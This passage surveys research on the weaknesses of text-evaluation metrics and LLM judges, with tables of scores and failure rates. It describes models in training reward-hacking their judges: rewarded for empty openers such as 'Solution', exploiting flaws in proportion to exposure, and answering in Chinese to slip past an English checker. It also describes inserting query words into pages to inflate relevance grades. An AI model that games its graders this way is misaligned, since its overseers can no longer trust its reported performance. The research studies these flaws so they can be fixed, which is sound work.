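MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, using the vector of each text's last token. In GPT-2, this vector mostly reflects nearby words, so damage at the start of a text barely changes it. He et al. recommend other encoders, such as RoBERTa. But with RoBERTa, changing 4% of the text in passages of about 256 tokens lowers the MAUVE score by 96%, which is also disproportionate.

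Perplexity, like BARTScore, measures how predictable a text is to a language model, so it favours common phrases and repetition. UniEval asks a language model questions such as whether a summary is coherent, and its score is the probability of the answer "Yes". A candidate that merely stated that it was coherent, consistent and relevant, without summarising anything, got a higher UniEval score than the human summaries. The string metric ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126 for the same text, so checking it would have revealed the problem.

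### Copying an article instead of summarising it

He and colleagues also submitted each whole article as its own summary. Copying the source in a translation task produces text in the wrong language, whereas a copied news article is in the right language, well written and faithful to the source.

| Metric | Human summary | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.181 | −0.177 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.266 | 0.332 |
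| BERTScore $F_1$ | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness version | −1.376 | −0.368 |
| UniEval, consistency with the article | 0.859 | 0.946 |
| UniEval, relevance | 0.781 | 0.869 |
| UniEval, overall | 0.864 | 0.920 |

UniEval's consistency score for a copied article is arguably correct, because an article cannot contradict itself. He and colleagues accept that copying does not harm any of the four qualities UniEval measures. The copied article fails as a summary because it leaves nothing out, and none of the four scores penalizes that.

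BARTScore's faithfulness version averages the log-probability of each token given the article, and copied tokens are very easy to predict, so copying raises the score. Summing the log-probabilities instead puts the human summary ahead (−83 against −166), but it would also favour summaries that are too short.

A length limit catches a summary that copies the whole article, but not one that copies only the first three sentences. Perhaps it shouldn't catch the latter, because extractive summarisers deliberately build summaries from the article's own sentences. Rejecting candidates that share long passages with the source is sensible for translation, but in summarisation it would also reject acceptable candidates, so the grader has to judge whether the copied sentences were the important ones.

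### A metric as a rival generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection to grading without a reference. A generation model scores possible outputs for an input, and a search procedure looks for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric $M$ also scores a candidate $h$ using only the source $s$, so it can be used in the same way to find its own favourite output:

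$$h^* = \arg\max_h M(s, h)$$

$h^*$ gets the highest possible score on this metric, so a system that writes something better can only match that score or get a lower one. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that using such a metric amounts to evaluating one generator with another.

They looked for $h^*$ in three ways. For Prism-src, the reference-free version of Prism, they translated with the metric's own translation model. For COMET-QE, they reranked the candidates of an existing system. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most. QuestEval scores a summary by generating questions from the article and the summary and checking whether each text answers the questions from the other.

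All three searches produced higher scores than any competing system. For German into English, reranking raised the best COMET-QE score from 0.347 to 0.478. But reference-based metrics often rated these outputs as average or worse. In one example, the German word "Kater" means a hangover but can also mean a tomcat. Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which the man has "one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human translation.

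QuestEval also scored nearly all the systems in two summarisation datasets above the human summaries. Deutsch and colleagues then used each metric's $h^*$ in place of a human reference and scored the systems against it with a reference-based metric. The resulting scores correlated with the original metric's scores at 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval.

The formal argument is limited because it applies equally to a human reader who grades without a reference, since that reader also has a favourite output. The correlations are also ambiguous, because if good translations resemble one another, good systems will be close to any good translation, including $h^*$, even without bias. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that similarity to Prism-src's own output distorted its ranking of systems. The low scores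 for human texts are stronger evidence of bias, although Deutsch and colleagues assumed, without asking human raters, that the human texts were better.

### Do LLM judges favour machine-written text?

A reference-free LLM judge also scores a candidate using only the input, and it is itself a generator. But the bias should be strongest when the score is the probability that the model would write the candidate. He et al. found this bias with GPT-2 perplexity. Small and medium GPT-2 each gave their best scores to text from a generator of their own size, although OPT-2.7b, a larger outside model, ranked text from large GPT-2 first. An LLM judge writes a verdict instead, and it can give a high rating to text that it would be unlikely to write. In this respect it is closer to COMET-QE, which was trained on human ratings and seemed less biased against human translations than Prism-src.

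*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small judge models, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge compared a human summary with a machine-written one, both about 100 words long. It saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest chose the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one, as measured by an average of BLEU and ROUGE scores.

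Part of this trend would appear with any judge that has a preference. Fang and colleagues produced additional high-overlap summaries by asking models to rephrase the human ones while keeping long phrases. When two summaries are nearly identical, the judge's choice is more likely to depend on the order in which they are presented. Without human ratings, it is also unclear whether the judges were biased or the machine summaries were better.

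*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports the opposite preference, so LLM judges do not always favour machine-written text. Five models each compared human summaries with those written by the other models, and the human summaries won 70% to 95% of comparisons with each model. Human evaluators also favoured the human summaries. The advantage was clear for informativeness and faithfulness, but several models matched or slightly beat humans on coherence or conciseness. Stronger judges or better human summaries could explain the disagreement with Fang and colleagues.

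LLM judges do seem to use something like $h^*$ when a question has a factual answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a judge to find errors in short answers. It wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it received only the answer, and 54% when it also received the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and use it as a reference, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

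*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Judges became less accurate when the reference answer contradicted what they had learned in training, but not when the researchers replaced it with one that matched their training. These judges sometimes failed to use the reference, while translation metrics often rely on it too heavily.

### One reference among many good answers

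A correct reference can also mislead a judge. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained errors. The judge received the summary alone or with the article, a correct human summary, or both. Balanced accuracy averages the share of wrong sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge also receives | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
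|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 0.769 |
| Human summary | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and human summary | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge a correct human summary along with the article removed most of the benefit of providing the article. The judge appears to mark a faithful sentence as unsupported when it mentions a fact that the human summary omits. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the human summary even when it has both texts because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. COMET relies on the reference in a similar way, but the harm is greater here because a good summary can differ from the reference in content as well as wording.

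The reference answer helped on questions with one correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and answer alone, 0.852 with a background text added, and 0.919 with the reference answer added instead of the background text. Using both raised accuracy by 0.051 over the background text alone. The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, but two repeated runs gave almost the same figures.

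Shared words can influence a judge even without a reference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied judges that decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The researchers added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. A sentence that used the query's words without its meaning raised the relevance grades, and inserting the full query overrode the judge's assessment in most cases. Search engines are an obvious target because website owners can add such a sentence to any of their pages.

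German legal essays provide a counterexample. In *BenGER* (2026), an LLM judge and human graders marked 45 solutions against a reference solution. BLEU correlated with the human grades at 0.70, so better solutions tended to share more wording with the reference. But the judge's grade minus the human grade correlated with BLEU at −0.54, so the judge gave less credit for shared wording than the humans did. This could partly reflect how the judge used the scale. If it gave middling grades to both good and bad essays, it would underrate the good ones, which have higher overlap, regardless of how it treated shared wording.

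### Answers with no content

Some LLM judges accept answers that share nothing with the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to reward answers that agreed with a reference answer. The model in training began to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them.

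They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of mathematical and general questions. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the response, and had to label the response correct or incorrect. The table shows how often it wrongly labelled these responses correct.

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and dataset |
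|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Similarity to the reference cannot explain these results, because a lone colon does not resemble any answer. A judge's training data probably contains few responses like this, just as COMET's contained few empty translations.

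The last three rows show the effect of training. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B after training on 160,000 graded answers. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples, each the first sentence of a model's solution, labelled "no". The graded answers alone removed most of the errors, and the added examples mainly improved the worst cases. Agreement with human graders stayed about the same. The test responses did not appear in the added data, so the training generalised at least to blanks and punctuation.

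Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five runs was unreliable. It lowered the average error rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics. On one set of school arithmetic problems, the larger model's error rate fell from 87.6% to 0%, possibly because a judge given the question solves the problem itself, matches its own result to the reference and outputs "yes". On general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Outside mathematics, a judge often needs the question to tell whether an answer is right.

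### Which flaws a model learns to exploit

A newer audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), tested seven judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 empty or formulaic responses and found large differences between them. The small specialised judge xVerify accepted each response on at most 0.4% of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, accepted essentially one of the 14.

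A flaw affects training only if the model being trained happens to produce the response. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of outputs that consist of the response, $\hat p$, by the judge's false-positive rate, FPR. With $N$ outputs per training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded ones is

$$\text{exposure} = N \, \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

The runs used 256 outputs per step. A response that makes up 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% of outputs and that the judge accepts 90% of the time would earn about one. The first is therefore the greater danger, despite its lower acceptance rate.

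Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 main runs. In 12 of them, the model learned to exploit a flaw, and the first response it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That response also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs. One judge was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, while the original model did so on 13%. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in one.

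These runs overstate the immediate risk, because Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model to produce the responses. Before that teaching, only 19 of its 174,760 outputs were such responses, and runs without it showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The problems also had single correct answers, so the results don't show how easily a model would find flaws in a judge of essays or advice.

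### Answers in the wrong language

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges notice foreign words in an answer. It paired 1,203 answers in seven languages with worse versions, in which GPT-4o had inserted words from other languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the clean version in 54% of cases, barely above chance. GPT-4o itself did so in 69%, GPT-4 in 83%, and Self-Taught-Evaluator, an open 70-billion-parameter judge, in 98%. Five reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict, ranged from 71% to 88%. Performance therefore varied greatly even among judges of the same period, though all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

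Judges can also favour an answer that is entirely in the wrong language. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used HealthBench, a set of medical questions with English grading criteria. In exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average grade, which suggests that the judge rewarded answers in the same language as the criteria. If so, the English criteria act somewhat like a reference in the wrong language.

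This is not a general preference for English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, showed four judges the same 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Changing the language reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the judges' choices, and all four were most accurate in English. But when two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and otherwise chose the Chinese one more often. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that the judge M-Prometheus-14B was relatively weak when the correct answer was not in English and the other answer was, possibly because it had been trained only on comparisons between answers in the same language.

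Using the wrong language is always an error in translation, but whether it counts as one in an open-ended answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The judge prompt in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) tells the judge to ignore the language of an answer if the central fact is correct, because the study measures knowledge and labels language separately. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026) penalizes the wrong language, giving 2 points out of 5 to an answer mainly in the wrong language and 1 to an empty answer.

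Whether a judge takes language into account can greatly change a model's score. *CURE-Med* (2026) scores medical answers separately for correctness and language. OpenBioLLM-Llama3-8B was correct in 36.62% of cases but used the requested language in only 1.47%. A judge that ignored language would give it 36.62%, while one that required both could give it at most 1.47%.

A grader that ignores the language of an answer is riskier when it also supplies the reward for training. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model trained on English medical questions, with rewards from a checker that looked for contradictions between the answers and the evidence. In one setup, the model gave 64.4% of its answers in Chinese. The paper's explanation is that the checker worked in English and so was less likely to catch contradictions in Chinese answers. The fix was to add an instruction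 to answer in English and retrain the model.

As in translation, mixed-language text can pass a language check in the reward. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), models trained with such a check and a separate reward for good reasoning often mixed Chinese and English words into text that was supposed to be in another language, such as Thai. The text apparently contained enough of the requested language to pass the check, while the reasoning still relied on the models' strongest languages.
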